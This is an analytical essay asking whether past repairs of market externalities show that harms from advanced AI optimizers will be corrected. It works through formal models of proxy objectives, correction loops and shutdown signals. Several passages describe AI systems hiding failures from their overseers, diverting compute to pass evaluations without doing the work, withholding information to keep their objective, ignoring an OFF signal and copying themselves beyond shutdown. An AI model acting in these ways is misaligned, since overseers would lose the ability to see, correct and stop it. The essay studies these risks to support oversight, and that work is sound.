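# Where the market externality precedent breaks down for advanced AI optimizers

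## How externalities were repaired, and why some expect the same for AI

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is missing from its price. The standard example is a polluting factory. Suppose it spends $100 making a ton of a chemical and sells it for $110, while the smoke from each ton does $30 of damage to people living nearby, in medical bills and lost tourist trade. The owner keeps producing because each ton earns a $10 profit, but society as a whole loses $20 per ton. The general rule, from Helbling's *What Are Externalities?* (2010), is that a firm produces too much when its private costs are lower than the costs to society.

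Internalizing the cost means making whoever causes it take it into account. The British economist Arthur Pigou suggested in 1920 that governments tax polluters by the amount of harm they do. A $30 tax turns the factory's $10 profit into a $20 loss, so the owner stops or buys a filter. A liability rule has the same effect, because the neighbours can sue for the $30. A government can also forbid the smoke. Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that the parties might bargain instead. Stopping costs the owner $10 a ton and saves the neighbours $30, so any payment in between leaves both better off. Such bargains need clear property rights, cheap negotiation and two sides with roughly the same information, and thousands of strangers breathing the same air seldom have all of these. None of these methods aims at zero harm. If the smoke did only $5 of damage a ton, the owner would rightly pay the tax and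 keep going.

Some people expect the harms of powerful AI systems to be repaired as earlier externalities were. They expect that when a system damages something nobody priced, people will complain, and a tax, law or lawsuit will fix it. Whether this is reasonable depends on what fixed the earlier harms and whether it would still exist.

### Profit and scores

Firms and AI agents can be compared because both are optimizers, meaning systems that search for actions scoring high on some objective. Markets and ranking algorithms are optimizers too. An optimizer usually pursues a proxy objective, an incomplete, measurable goal that stands in for everything people care about. Whatever the proxy leaves out is an omitted variable. A factory's proxy is profit, for example, and its omitted variable is clean air.

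Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, extend this to AI with a hypothetical developer who builds a recommendation model to maximize engagement on a social network, learns that it is increasing political polarization, and leaves it running. They call this a failure of social alignment, because the system does what its operator wants but harms other people. In a failure of direct alignment, the system does not do what its operator wants. For example, a developer removes race from a résumé screener's training data to keep it fair, but the screener still infers race from names and addresses. The factory mostly has the social problem, but an AI system can have both at once. A tax on the operator helps with the direct problem only if the operator knows how to fix it.

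Economists have met something like this before. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI system's objective to an incomplete contract, meaning one that fails to spell out what each side should do in every situation. No employer can write down everything a good employee should avoid doing, and no programmer can write a complete objective either. (There is also a formal result giving conditions under which optimizing an incomplete objective leaves people worse off.)

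Some experimental evidence supports the comparison between AI and market externalities. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), researchers gave a language model the same business scenario with and without an instruction to pursue profit. With the instruction, the model rated the same problem as less severe, and the rate at which it escalated the matter to the company's board fell by 13.9 percentage points. That is worse than plain neglect, since the board could have ordered a fix. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports experiments in which optimizing language models for market success made them misaligned. Its economic point is the same as for smokestack pollution: the public typically bears the cost of deceptive sales pitches and disinformation, and the organizations running the models pay only if a court finds them liable.

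### The argument from precedent

Laid out in steps, the optimistic argument goes roughly like this:

1. Firms and markets are powerful optimizers with proxy objectives, and the things those proxies omit have suffered for it.
2. People noticed the damage and repaired it, through taxes, rules, lawsuits and bargains, before it became catastrophic.
3. Advanced AI systems with incomplete goals will be optimizers of the same general kind, doing harm of the same general kind.
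4. Whatever made the earlier repairs possible will still be in place when AI systems do their harm.
5. So people will repair the harm from AI before it becomes catastrophic.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The second holds for only some harms. Greenhouse gases are the obvious exception. Helbling called them the most pressing externality of 2010, because the costs fall on the whole world and few mechanisms make the people who benefit from emitting take those costs into account. The fourth premise is easy to leave unstated, but much of the argument depends on it.

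Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives a more detailed version of the argument, though on the whole it takes the danger seriously. Carlsmith notes that pharmaceutical companies also race each other to market without a race to the bottom on drug safety, possibly because market forces, regulation and legal liability set a high enough minimum standard. Failures can be expensive for the firm too. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 (which Carlsmith dates to 2017) cost about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. So a company considering deploying a dangerous AI system has selfish reasons not to. But Carlsmith worries that those reasons cover only part of the harm. Each deployment may add only a little risk, as each car adds only a little carbon, and the small risks accumulate across many companies that never agreed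 to take on the total risk.

### Do corporations already refute the case for catastrophe?

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, gives the clearest statement of the precedent in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She first sets out the usual argument for catastrophe. The argument is that people will build superhuman AI systems that pursue goals, and that those goals will probably be bad, since good goals are hard to specify and bad ones can be profitable for a time. For example, an AI told only to maximize company revenue might serve the company well until it had enough influence to harm society openly. The last step is that such systems would be able to take control of the future, quickly or slowly.

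Grace then restates the same argument, replacing "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals. Nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the goals humanity would choose, and "maximize revenue" is a dangerous kind of goal. Corporations can do things no individual can, and they gather power and resources. The original argument therefore implies that they are on the way to ending human control of the world. But they cause real problems that people and human organizations keep under control, "for some definition of 'under control'". So the argument "proves too much about corporations", and something must be wrong or missing in it.

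Grace anticipates the natural reply that corporations differ from AI because they consist of humans, are not clever enough, or do not act toward a single goal. She responds that the argument for catastrophe must then include these differences, so that it applies to AI but not to Walmart. This seems right, though it is a modest demand. Grace's conclusion is also modest. She considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern but does not see how anyone concludes that it is overwhelmingly likely.

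In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue mainly that a corporation has no clear route to becoming more powerful than humanity. Its employees are a small share of the world's people, only partly want the same things, and are hard to coordinate. They think AI systems have no such limit, and that developers will keep making them more capable because the problems people want solved keep getting harder. In an aside, they grant that economic competition might produce very bad outcomes over the long run even without AI, but they expect this to happen much more slowly than AI progress.

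Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article from a wiki about AI alignment, covers the differences in more detail. A company can hire ten thousand people, but they will still think at human speed. Adding people also helps with some tasks and barely helps with others. Boeing designs far better airliners than any single engineer could, but a company the size of Microsoft entering a Go tournament in 2010 would have played about as well as its best player. Companies also operate among rival firms, governments and an opinionated public, which are their equals and work at the same pace. The law can punish an executive personally for something that would have benefited the firm. Even tobacco companies employ only humans, who would refuse to carry out a plan that would kill them too.

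These replies do weaken premise 3. I think their effect on premise 4 is more interesting, because almost every difference they list also helped people correct corporations. Staff can leak documents or quit, regulators can keep up with companies, and courts can jail executives. If the replies are right, corporations stayed roughly under control because of features that a sufficiently advanced AI system might lack.

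The replies to Grace's objection are weaker for AI systems no more powerful than a large company, and the objection mostly holds there. The threshold for "more powerful than humanity" also changes over time. A modern soldier could defeat many sixteenth-century ones, but no single soldier can take over a country today, because everyone else has modern weapons too. People may likewise get better at controlling AI systems, and use some of them to keep others in check. Whether control will improve as fast as capability is an important open empirical question.

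Another reply is that Grace picked the wrong human organizations. If the worry is about the most powerful optimizers, the fitting comparison is governments, which are the most powerful human organizations. Their record is much less reassuring. They have built nuclear stockpiles and come close to using them, and some have seized enormous power and brought disaster on millions of people. But no government has ever ruled everybody, and none has lasted forever. Governments are also supposed to answer to their citizens, which makes them an imperfect stand-in for something that maximizes profit or a score.

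Companies look tame partly because governments are more powerful than they are. No state would let a private company keep its own nuclear arsenal. Companies' good behaviour is therefore poor evidence of how an optimizer would behave with nothing more powerful above it. Still, people have drawn opposite lessons from the analogy between corporations and AI. In the video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation?*, Robert Miles describes people who accept it and conclude that corporations themselves are the threat and need much tighter control.

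### How the repairs could stop working

Even if the precedent holds at first, it might later fail in the way Paul Christiano describes in *What failure looks like* (2019), without a sudden takeover by a malicious machine. Christiano distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from those that are not. Trial and error can find ways to reduce reported crime, but it is much worse at finding ways to reduce actual crime, because nobody has a score for that. Machine learning widens the gap by making trial and error much more powerful, while human reasoning about what people really want improves little.

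In the early period, people cope by replacing proxies that have gone wrong with better ones and adding restrictions against the worst abuses. Pigou would have recognized this as externality repair. In an example from a reader's comment under the essay, a city rewards a system for lowering reported crime, and the system lowers it by making the report form longer. Officials notice quickly and change the measure.

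Later the systems become too complex for people to work out which patch would help, so people hand the patching to trial and error as well. The repair process then has an easily measured target of its own. In the crime example, the city might reward its oversight system for public confidence in the police. Christiano imagines law enforcement eventually creating a false sense of security, hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. The same variable is still omitted, and the system now also optimizes the instruments people would use to see it.

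In the last stage, millions of optimizers together work against any large attempt at repair. They resist reforms that would lower their scores, much as companies lobby against bills that would lower their profits. Some states may slow down, but they fall behind economically and militarily. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they really will be getting richer for a while.

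The second part of the essay is about AI systems that come to seek influence because doing so scores well in training. These systems behave well while good behaviour benefits them, and may stop during a crisis, when people can no longer recover. The first part assumes only that optimizers keep getting better at what they were already doing.

Christiano offered this as a scenario, and wrote in the comments that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. The commenter who gave the crime version also saw reason for hope, arguing that a system would have to fail and be patched many times before it found a trick nobody could see, and that by then the public would trust such systems much less and deploy them more slowly. The argument has merit, but each round of patching also removes the tricks people can see and leaves the hidden ones.

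Carl Shulman, another commenter, doubted that the middle period would last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI will use it to build better-aligned AI and undo things like click-maximizing feeds, while people who have already lost the power to reverse such things will go on to lose nearly everything. Christiano agreed that the period in which people could still have acted might be quite short in calendar time. This is a difficulty for the argument from precedent, because repairs could work well right up to the point where they stop working.

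### Hanson's objection from the study of agents

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Christiano in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. Economists have written extensively about principals, who delegate tasks, and agents, who carry them out. When a principal cannot see everything the agent knows and does, the agent can extract extra reward, called an agency rent, and the principal gets less than a perfect agent would deliver. Hanson reads Christiano as predicting that, as AI agents get smarter, these losses will grow so large that people end up far worse off than if they had never delegated.

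According to Hanson, nothing in the literature supports that. Its models usually assume perfectly rational agents, which are as smart as agents can be, and the losses are still limited. The natural guess is that rents grow in proportion to the value of the work. Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old who inherits a kingdom and needs ministers to run it. It is far from obvious that the child would do worse with more capable ministers, and Hanson suspects the child would do better.

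Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson tested this in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), partly by asking the people concerned. Christiano told them that in his story, ordinary rents are enough to make AI systems collectively rich, which gives people, once the only power in the world, a competitor. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. The main loss comes later, when AI systems use what they have gained. Models of delegation do not cover what agents do with their earnings.

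Carlier and Davidson also found that the literature contains much less about clever agents than its size suggests. After a long search and conversations with several contract theorists, they found two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. The economist Daniel Garrett told them that dropping this assumption easily breaks a model. If a principal rewards an agent for cutting carbon dioxide and fails to think of some chemical reaction that would do so and kill everyone, the contract rewards killing everyone. Theorists find this result too immediate to be interesting. Nearly all the models also assume that institutions will detect and punish abuses by agents. Stuart Armstrong, in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, replied to Hanson that nobody can count on this with powerful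 AI agents. Carlier and Davidson partly answer that people would promptly stop using AI systems they could not hold to a contract, which works if people notice the problem and can still easily stop.

Hanson says delegation is harder when agents' actions and information are well hidden, when agents are hard to replace, and when they can easily coordinate with each other. Greater intelligence is not on his list, but his claim is that smarter agents are no worse *all else equal*, and pessimists object that all else will not be equal. Competition makes delegation easier, since a customer can copy one AI system or switch to another far more easily than an employer can train a new worker. The young monarch is similarly protected, because rival ministers watch each other and any of them could end up before a judge.

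A newer model lets one see the two sides pull against each other. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, imagines firms whose AI agents can divert part of their computing capacity to an unauthorised task, such as passing evaluations without doing the work. An agent with capacity *A* picks the diverted amount *b* to maximize

*m*(*X*) · Π(*A* − *b*) + *f*(*b*).

Here Π is the firm's profit from the capacity left for useful work, and *f*(*b*) is the agent's score from the unauthorised task. The total diversion by all agents, *X*, raises the probability *q* of an economy-wide loss that leaves only a fraction ρ of everyone's income. The expected share of profit that survives is *m* = 1 − *q* + ρ*q*.

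Price changes restrain diversion, as Hanson might hope. When agents divert capacity, firms have fewer useful AI services and want fewer workers to go with them, so wages fall and the remaining useful work becomes more profitable at the margin. Since the agent gives profit some weight, it diverts less than it otherwise would. But the shared loss reduces profit without reducing the score. If ρ is one half, *m* is 0.95 when *q* is 10%. If heavy diversion raises *q* to 40%, *m* falls to 0.8. Each unit of honest work is then worth a fifth less to the agent than it would be without risk, while the value of cheating is unchanged. As a result, the same economy can settle into a state with either little diversion or a lot.

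Investors make this worse, because each takes the shared risk as given when deciding how much AI capacity to install. That is an ordinary externality, and in the one-sector version of the model, under Pinter's conditions, a small coordinated cut in capacity makes people better off. In a two-sector example, however, the market can invest too little in one sector, so a blunt tax might backfire. Pinter asked frontier language models for plausible numbers, and their central answers gave low diversion and little amplification from shared risk, "for now". Such guesses about a stylized economy are weak evidence, and the model's structure is more informative. Markets correct part of the problem themselves but correct less of it as the shared risk grows, and the remedy requires someone who can coordinate the cut. The owners in the model also know exactly what their agents are pursuing, which leaves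 out the case Garrett described.

So Hanson is right that "smarter agents are worse agents" is not a law of economics, but Christiano's scenario does not depend on it being one. Ben Garfinkel's objection, which Carlier and Davidson report, may be the better one, and it is the broadest form of the argument from precedent. He commented that since the industrial revolution people have relied on more and more proxies and optimized them harder and harder, and life has kept getting better. One reply is that harder optimization may help up to some point and hurt beyond it, and the improvement so far would not show where that point is. But it matters whether life improved because the proxies were decent or because people kept correcting them.

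### The correction loop

If the market precedent depends on correction, then how correction works matters. A correction loop has four steps: people notice a harm, those who suffer it press for change, someone changes the optimizer's goal or limits, and someone undoes the damage. Any step can fail, so each is a condition to check in actual cases.

People have to notice the harm. That takes a feedback channel, meaning any route by which information about harm reaches people able to act on it, such as measurements, the press, research or complaints. Korinek and Balwit treat knowledge of a system's effects as a precondition for everything else, and point out that the operator may not know about the harm and may have little reason to find out. With AI, training can also hide the evidence. For example, Carlsmith notes that penalizing a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that get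 caught. More capable systems are also better at predicting what humans will detect, so the number of visible failures could fall while the underlying problem remains.

The harmed people also need political voice, meaning the ability to make decision-makers respond, whether through votes, courts, protest, strikes or others' need for their labour and taxes. A factory owner who ignores the neighbours may still have to listen to the workers. Much of this leverage comes from being useful, so the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, that people lose influence as economies and states need them less, matters for repairing externalities as well as for jobs.

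The correction also has to arrive in time. The correction delay runs from the start of a harm until a correction takes effect, so it includes the time needed to solve the problem after someone notices it. How long is too long depends on how fast the harm grows. An early failure in a weak AI system is a useful warning, but Carlsmith observes that researchers and lawmakers have little chance to learn from it if highly capable systems follow soon after.

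Lastly, someone has to be able to undo the damage. In Carlsmith's easy case, a lab notices an AI system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. In his hard case, the system has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world. Engineers learned to build safe aircraft through many crashes, each with damage confined to the crash site. Trial and error works poorly for an escaped virus because it keeps spreading.

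The claim that past repair *depended* on these four things is causal, and a list of success stories cannot establish it. Suppose a country gave poor people the vote and then cleaned up its water. The vote may have been the cause, but the country may also have been getting richer, pipes may have become cheaper, or the rich may have been catching cholera too. If the cause was cheaper pipes, a loss of political voice would matter less for future repairs than the pessimists think. The record of harms also leans towards those that people survived and could fix, because a harm that wiped out the people it fell on left none of them to cite it as a precedent.

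The record is also patchier than the word "repair" suggests. Ninety years after Pigou proposed his tax, Helbling described the largest externality, greenhouse gas emissions, as one that the world had barely begun to price. Scientists had noticed the problem and many of the people harmed could vote, but many others lived in countries with no say over the biggest emitters or had not been born. The repairs that did come often followed decades of damage and left some of it in place. People could live with these delays because most of the harms grew slowly enough that late repairs could still help.

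## A mathematical model of correcting an optimizer while it runs

Optimizing an incomplete objective can leave people worse off than they were before the optimization began. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) work out when this happens and how far a human can prevent it by intervening along the way. Their analysis of intervention is in effect a small mathematical model of the correction loop.

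In the model, a human cares about *L* attributes of the world and, other things being equal, prefers more of each. The human cannot write them all down, so the robot (meaning any AI agent) gets a proxy objective that depends on only *J* of them, where *J* is less than *L*. The remaining attributes are the omitted variables. All the attributes draw on one limited budget of resources, so once it runs out, one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

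The running example is a system that recommends content on a social network. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). True utility is A + B + C + D. User attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers put only A and B in the proxy.

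### One goal and no intervention

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimizer pursues the same proxy forever and eventually settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor in that state. If content diversity were still above its floor, the optimizer could lower it slightly without reducing the proxy score and use the freed attention for advertising. That would raise the proxy score, so the state would not be final. The proxy doesn't have to penalize diversity for this to happen, as long as diversity uses something that could produce revenue instead.

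This need not be a disaster, because a floor may be high enough to do little harm, or the gains in revenue and engagement may outweigh the losses. A second theorem gives a condition for serious damage, called compactness. It requires that, for every level of utility *u*, however low, the set of states that fit the budget and are worth at least *u* is closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction either exceeds the budget or makes the world bad. This condition is necessary and sufficient for the following result. For any *u* and any incomplete proxy, if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough, pursuing the proxy to the end brings true utility down to *u* or below, whichever attributes the designers choose and whatever algorithm the optimizer uses.

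### Checking at regular intervals

In the interactive version, the human looks at the state of the world after every interval of length δ (delta) and sends the robot the old proxy, a new proxy, or the signal OFF. After OFF, the robot makes no further changes.

In the worst case, checking the optimizer at intervals and being able to send OFF does not help at all. Suppose the optimizer raises revenue by a thousandth of a point per hour while lowering diversity by a thousand points per hour. The proxy is going up, so the optimizer is following its instructions, but by the first check the loss is already far larger than the gain. Shorter intervals do not fix this, because for any interval there are rates lopsided enough to leave the human worse off by the end of it. The only way to guarantee no loss is to send OFF at the very start, which also guarantees no benefit (Proposition 3 in the paper).

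An optimizer like that destroys a great deal of diversity for almost no revenue, which is odd for a competent system. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the optimizer is efficient, meaning that it never moves to a state if it could score at least as well on the proxy while disturbing some attribute less and no attribute more. It can still reduce diversity, but only as much as it needs to for revenue or engagement.

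Their Theorem 3 relies on this assumption and on the sensitivity of each attribute, which is the true utility gained per unit of budget spent on it. In symbols, sensitivity is (∂*U*/∂*sᵢ*) / (∂*K*/∂*sᵢ*), where *U* is true utility, *K* is the use of the budget and *sᵢ* is the attribute. For the recommender this is 1/(2*sᵢ*), so the scarcest attribute is the most sensitive. If the human puts the *J* most sensitive attributes in the proxy, then in some region around the current state every efficient gain on the proxy is also a gain in true utility, because resources move only from less sensitive attributes to more sensitive ones.

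As resources shift, the scarce attributes become less scarce and the guarantee eventually stops holding, so the human has to change the proxy before the optimizer leaves the region where it holds. If the optimizer moves the world at a speed of at most ε and the time between checks is δ, it can cover a distance of at most ε × δ between checks. Things improve as long as that distance fits inside the region. Because only the product matters, an optimizer ten times as fast is equally safe if the checks come ten times as often.

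### What the interactive version takes for granted

At each check, the human sees the entire state, including the attributes the proxy omits. The model therefore assumes perfect feedback for the noticing step of the correction loop. A real designer who left out well-being because nobody could measure it would still be unable to measure it at each check.

The robot also does as it is told, whether the message is a new goal or OFF. In the loop, this corresponds to harmed people pressing for change and someone then changing the optimizer's goal. Political voice is unnecessary in the model because the same person suffers the losses, notices them and controls the robot. The factory's neighbours could see the smoke, but they had to persuade someone else to act.

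The condition on correction delay requires δ to be short relative to the speed of the optimizer. In the model, the human interprets the reading, chooses a remedy and applies it instantly, so the delay never exceeds δ.

Finally, an attribute in the model can rise again after it has fallen. Attention that went to advertising can go back to diverse content at the same rate of exchange. In the model, then, the loop's last step, undoing the damage, is always possible.

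Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state two of these requirements explicitly. The robot must not change the world too quickly for people to react, which is the limit on speed, and it must not hinder changes to its objective. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe how a robot might hinder such changes. If it expects the human to rewrite its objective, it could withhold information to keep the one it has. Visibility and obedience would then fail together, and the human would have no reason to send OFF.

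### The recommender, period by period

The numerical path below illustrates how these conditions interact. It uses the paper's functions for the recommender but is not one of the paper's results.

Let revenue and engagement quality both equal *a*, and let diversity and well-being both equal *c*. The budget then becomes *a*² + *c*² = 50, and true utility is 2(*a* + *c*). Every floor is 0, because squares grow again below zero and this budget only makes sense for attributes that are not negative. The system starts at *a* = 1 and *c* = 7, which might describe a chronological feed that is varied and fairly healthy but earns very little. Each period, the optimizer lowers *c* by 1 and uses all the freed budget to raise *a*.

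| Periods elapsed | *c* | *a* | Proxy (A + B) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 16.00 |
| 1 | 6 | 3.74 | 7.48 | 19.48 |
| 2 | 5 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 20.00 |
| 3 | 4 | 5.83 | 11.66 | 19.66 |
| 4 | 3 | 6.40 | 12.81 | 18.81 |
| 5 | 2 | 6.78 | 13.56 | 17.56 |
| 6 | 1 | 7.00 | 14.00 | 16.00 |
| 7 | 0 | 7.07 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy is good at first because A and B each start with a sensitivity of 1/2, compared with 1/14 each for C and D, so A + B is the proxy that Theorem 3 recommends. Someone who objected to the system after one period would have been wrong about its effects so far. At *c* = 5 all four sensitivities equal 1/10 and the guarantee ends, but the proxy keeps rising for another five periods.

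A human who checks once per period sees utility fall for the first time at *c* = 4 and sends OFF. Utility ends at 19.66, slightly below the best possible value of 20 and well above the starting value of 16. Correction works here as supporters of the argument from precedent expect.

If the optimizer moves ten times as fast and the checks stay at the same times, it reaches the floor after seven-tenths of a period. At the first check, *c* = 0 and utility is 14.14, which is lower than before the system was switched on. The human still has perfect information and a working switch, but the time when utility was rising and the time when a warning would have been useful both fell between two checks. If the human then sent C + D as the new proxy, the optimizer would drive *a* to zero before the next check, and utility would again be 14.14.

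If *c* cannot be rebuilt, the human cannot go back to 20. This hardly matters at the original speed, where the human stops at 19.66, but at the higher speed the human stays at 14.14 permanently. Whether a harm is reversible therefore matters most when the correction comes late.

Suppose next that *c* can recover and the speed is the original one, but the reading of *c* shows only half of any loss. When *c* has fallen from 7 to 4, for example, the reading is 5.5. Apparent utility then keeps rising until *c* = 3, and the human sends OFF only at *c* = 2, when true utility is 17.56. If the reading is stuck at 7, the human never sends OFF, and apparent utility climbs to 28.14 while true utility falls to 14.14. A human who knew the budget exactly could catch both errors, because no state within the budget has a utility above 20, but nobody knows that maximum outside a toy model.

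If the gauge is accurate again but the optimizer ignores OFF, the human sees the first fall at *c* = 4, sends the signal, and then watches every later step down to 14.14. The human can see the decline but can't stop it, which is roughly the position of people who have a free press but no vote.

Another remedy in the paper depends less on speed. The designers can require the optimizer to hold every omitted attribute fixed, so that it can raise the proxy only in ways that reduce nothing else. At the starting point this achieves nothing, because C and D already use 98 of the 100 units in the budget and leave no room for A and B to grow. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get further by combining the restriction with regular checks. At each check, the human puts the most sensitive and the least sensitive attribute in the proxy and freezes the rest. With A + C as the proxy, the optimizer would trade diversity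 for revenue until both stood at 5, which gives the best available score. A second round with B + D brings utility to exactly 20, whatever the optimizer's speed. Under the model's assumptions, this procedure converges to the best state in general. But somebody has to know how much every attribute matters at every step, and the optimizer has to avoid disturbing a presumably long list of things that nobody has told it about.

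### Neth's objections

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the theorem about floors but argues that compactness is the wrong test of when optimizing a proxy does harm. In one way the condition is too weak, because it implies only that utility would collapse *if* some floor were low enough, and the actual floors may not be that low. Suppose two attributes, happiness *x* and beauty *y*, cannot go below zero and are subject to the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True utility is *x* + *y*, and the proxy is *x* alone. Compactness holds here. If the world starts at (2, 2), the optimizer moves it to about (4.25, 0), which eliminates beauty but raises true utility from 4 to about 4.25. If the world starts at (3, 3), the optimizer moves it to the same point, and true utility falls from 6 to about 4.25.

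Compactness is also too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, even though a proxy can clearly do harm when there is a limit to how bad things can get. If nothing could be worse than −100, for example, every feasible state would be worth at least −100. The condition ignores floors, so the set of feasible states is unbounded and cannot be compact.

Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance holds if, in every state that maximizes true utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. The optimizer ends with all of them at their floors, so it then misses the best state. Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and its fall to the floor would make things worse than today, whatever happened to the other attributes. An optimizer that settles on a final state then leaves people worse off than when it started. Neither condition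 requires precise numbers for how good the world is, and for Actual Balance it is enough to judge which of two states is better.

The recommender satisfies Minimal Balance but not Actual Balance. Minimal Balance holds because its best state has all four attributes at 5. Actual Balance fails because, with diversity alone at zero, the other three attributes can reach 5.77 each, for a total of 17.3, which beats the starting value of 16. The optimizer still ends up below where it started, because it drives both diversity and well-being to zero. Actual Balance is therefore sufficient for harm but not necessary. A weaker condition would be enough, that every state with *all* the omitted attributes at their floors is worse than today. The starting point also matters, because a proxy can destroy more value when the status quo is better. If the feed had begun one period further along the path, at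 19.48, Actual Balance would have held, because that value exceeds 17.3.

Neth also measures the loss from using a proxy. The ideal proxy loss is the difference in value between the best possible state and the state the proxy leads to, which for the recommender is 20 − 14.14 = 5.86. Discovering and pursuing the true objective is worthwhile if the value lost in doing so would be less than that. Measured against the status quo, the proxy loss is only 1.86.

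The most damaging criticism of the correction loop is that changing the proxy requires the kind of measurement that proxies are used to avoid. Designers use proxies because some of the things they care about are hard or impossible to measure. But to choose the next proxy, the human in the model must know the sensitivity of each attribute in the current state, which means measuring both the attribute and its effect on true utility. The recommender's designers would have to replace A + B when community well-being became more valuable than revenue, but they left well-being out because they could not measure it.

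Neth's more modest alternative is "chill optimization". People build the best proxy they can, run the optimizer, and stop it when things start getting worse. Then they try to improve the proxy and repeat. The human in the worked example who stopped at 19.66 was already doing this. Chill optimization doesn't guarantee reaching the best state, but it requires much less knowledge, because people only need to know whether things are getting better or worse overall.

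Neth does not think this is easy to know. Some effects arrive late, so utility may look fine before the damage shows. People also have to work out the cause. If well-being on a social network drops during an election campaign, either the feed or the campaign may be to blame, and if the feed was helping, switching it off makes matters worse. A policy may also continue for legal or institutional reasons after everyone can see that its proxy is failing. Finally, an AI system has to let people switch it off, which Neth considers a more tractable problem than finding the right proxy for every state.

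In defence of the precedent, a rough sense of direction has often been enough. The neighbours of a smoking factory could tell the air was getting worse without a complete theory of social welfare, and the chimney made the source fairly clear. Chill optimization suits harms this visible. It is much less suited to an optimizer whose effects are spread thinly over millions of people, or one that also influences what those people think is going on.

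### Listing every attribute is not enough

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that putting all the attributes in the proxy may not help if the proxy gets the trade-offs wrong. For example, an AI agent that runs a restaurant might value both the number of meals it serves and its customers' satisfaction, and have accurate data on both. A proxy that increases with each of them can still be highest when the agent serves as many meals as possible and sacrifices satisfaction completely.

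A possible state is on the frontier if no attribute can rise without another falling. Their general result is that for any state on the frontier, however little people like it, some proxy that rewards every attribute leads the optimizer there. One state on the recommender's frontier has revenue at 10 and everything else at 0, for a true utility of 10. So some proxy that counts all four attributes does worse than the proxy that omitted two, which led to a true utility of 14.14.

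Testing the agent before release does not exclude such cases either. In another version of the model, the developers make sure that the agent's values rarely differ from human values by more than a small tolerance across a continuous range of possible states. However strict this test is, some agent would pass it while ranking the worst state as the best, because its values can match human values everywhere except in a tiny region around that state. Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them, and the one in their proof is rather artificial. Still, the result is a reason to keep the ability to correct a system after release, however well it did on the tests.

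### What more capability does to a fixed goal

In the worked example, a faster optimizer with the same proxy turned a success into a failure. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a broader result about capability under consequentialist objectives, which score an agent on outcomes and ignore how it brought them about. Such objectives are attractive because a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

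Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold somewhere between the performance of two reference agents. The first knows nothing about its environment or about what people want. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little damage. The second understands its environment perfectly and pursues an arbitrary goal. In the cases that concern them, this agent does far worse, because it has the skill to rearrange the world into something people do not want.

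The main theorem sets a minimum on how much a proxy must convey about the designer's true preferences if a highly capable agent is to stay above that threshold. In simplified notation,

information in the proxy ≥ (1/*p*) × KL(*V* ‖ *v*).

Here *p* is the highest chance, averaged over the environments the agent might face, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. *V* is the safety threshold, and *v* is a number slightly above the average result of pursuing an arbitrary goal. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are. It grows when safe outcomes are rare among all possible outcomes. The factor 1/*p* is there because any one safe outcome may turn out to be unavailable, so the designer needs to describe a long list of alternatives.

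How alarming this is depends on the inputs. With *V* = 0.5, *v* = 0.01 and *p* equal to one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, a trivial amount of training data. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive figure by considering a coding agent whose outcomes are long records of future prompts, data and logs. They suggest that describing one such outcome might take terabytes and that a safe plan might need to cover millions or billions of them. They argue for these magnitudes informally rather than deriving them from the theorem.

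The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome tells the agent nothing about the value of any other, so an agent that learned one blackout was bad would have no idea whether the next one was. Human preferences are much more regular. A second theorem allows the agent to generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the required information could still be enormous, but their argument relies on further simplifications, and they leave more realistic kinds of generalization to future work. The mathematics therefore supports the conditional claim that if good outcomes are very rare and values generalize poorly, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed goal will do terrible things.

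They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, for any amount of information about human preferences, however small, there is a proxy that contains no more than that amount and still helps the agent. At some level of optimization, an agent using this proxy does better than one that knows nothing. As with the recommender at *c* = 5, the benefit depends on stopping at the right point. But this creates an awkward incentive for a company, because the first increases in capability do improve results.

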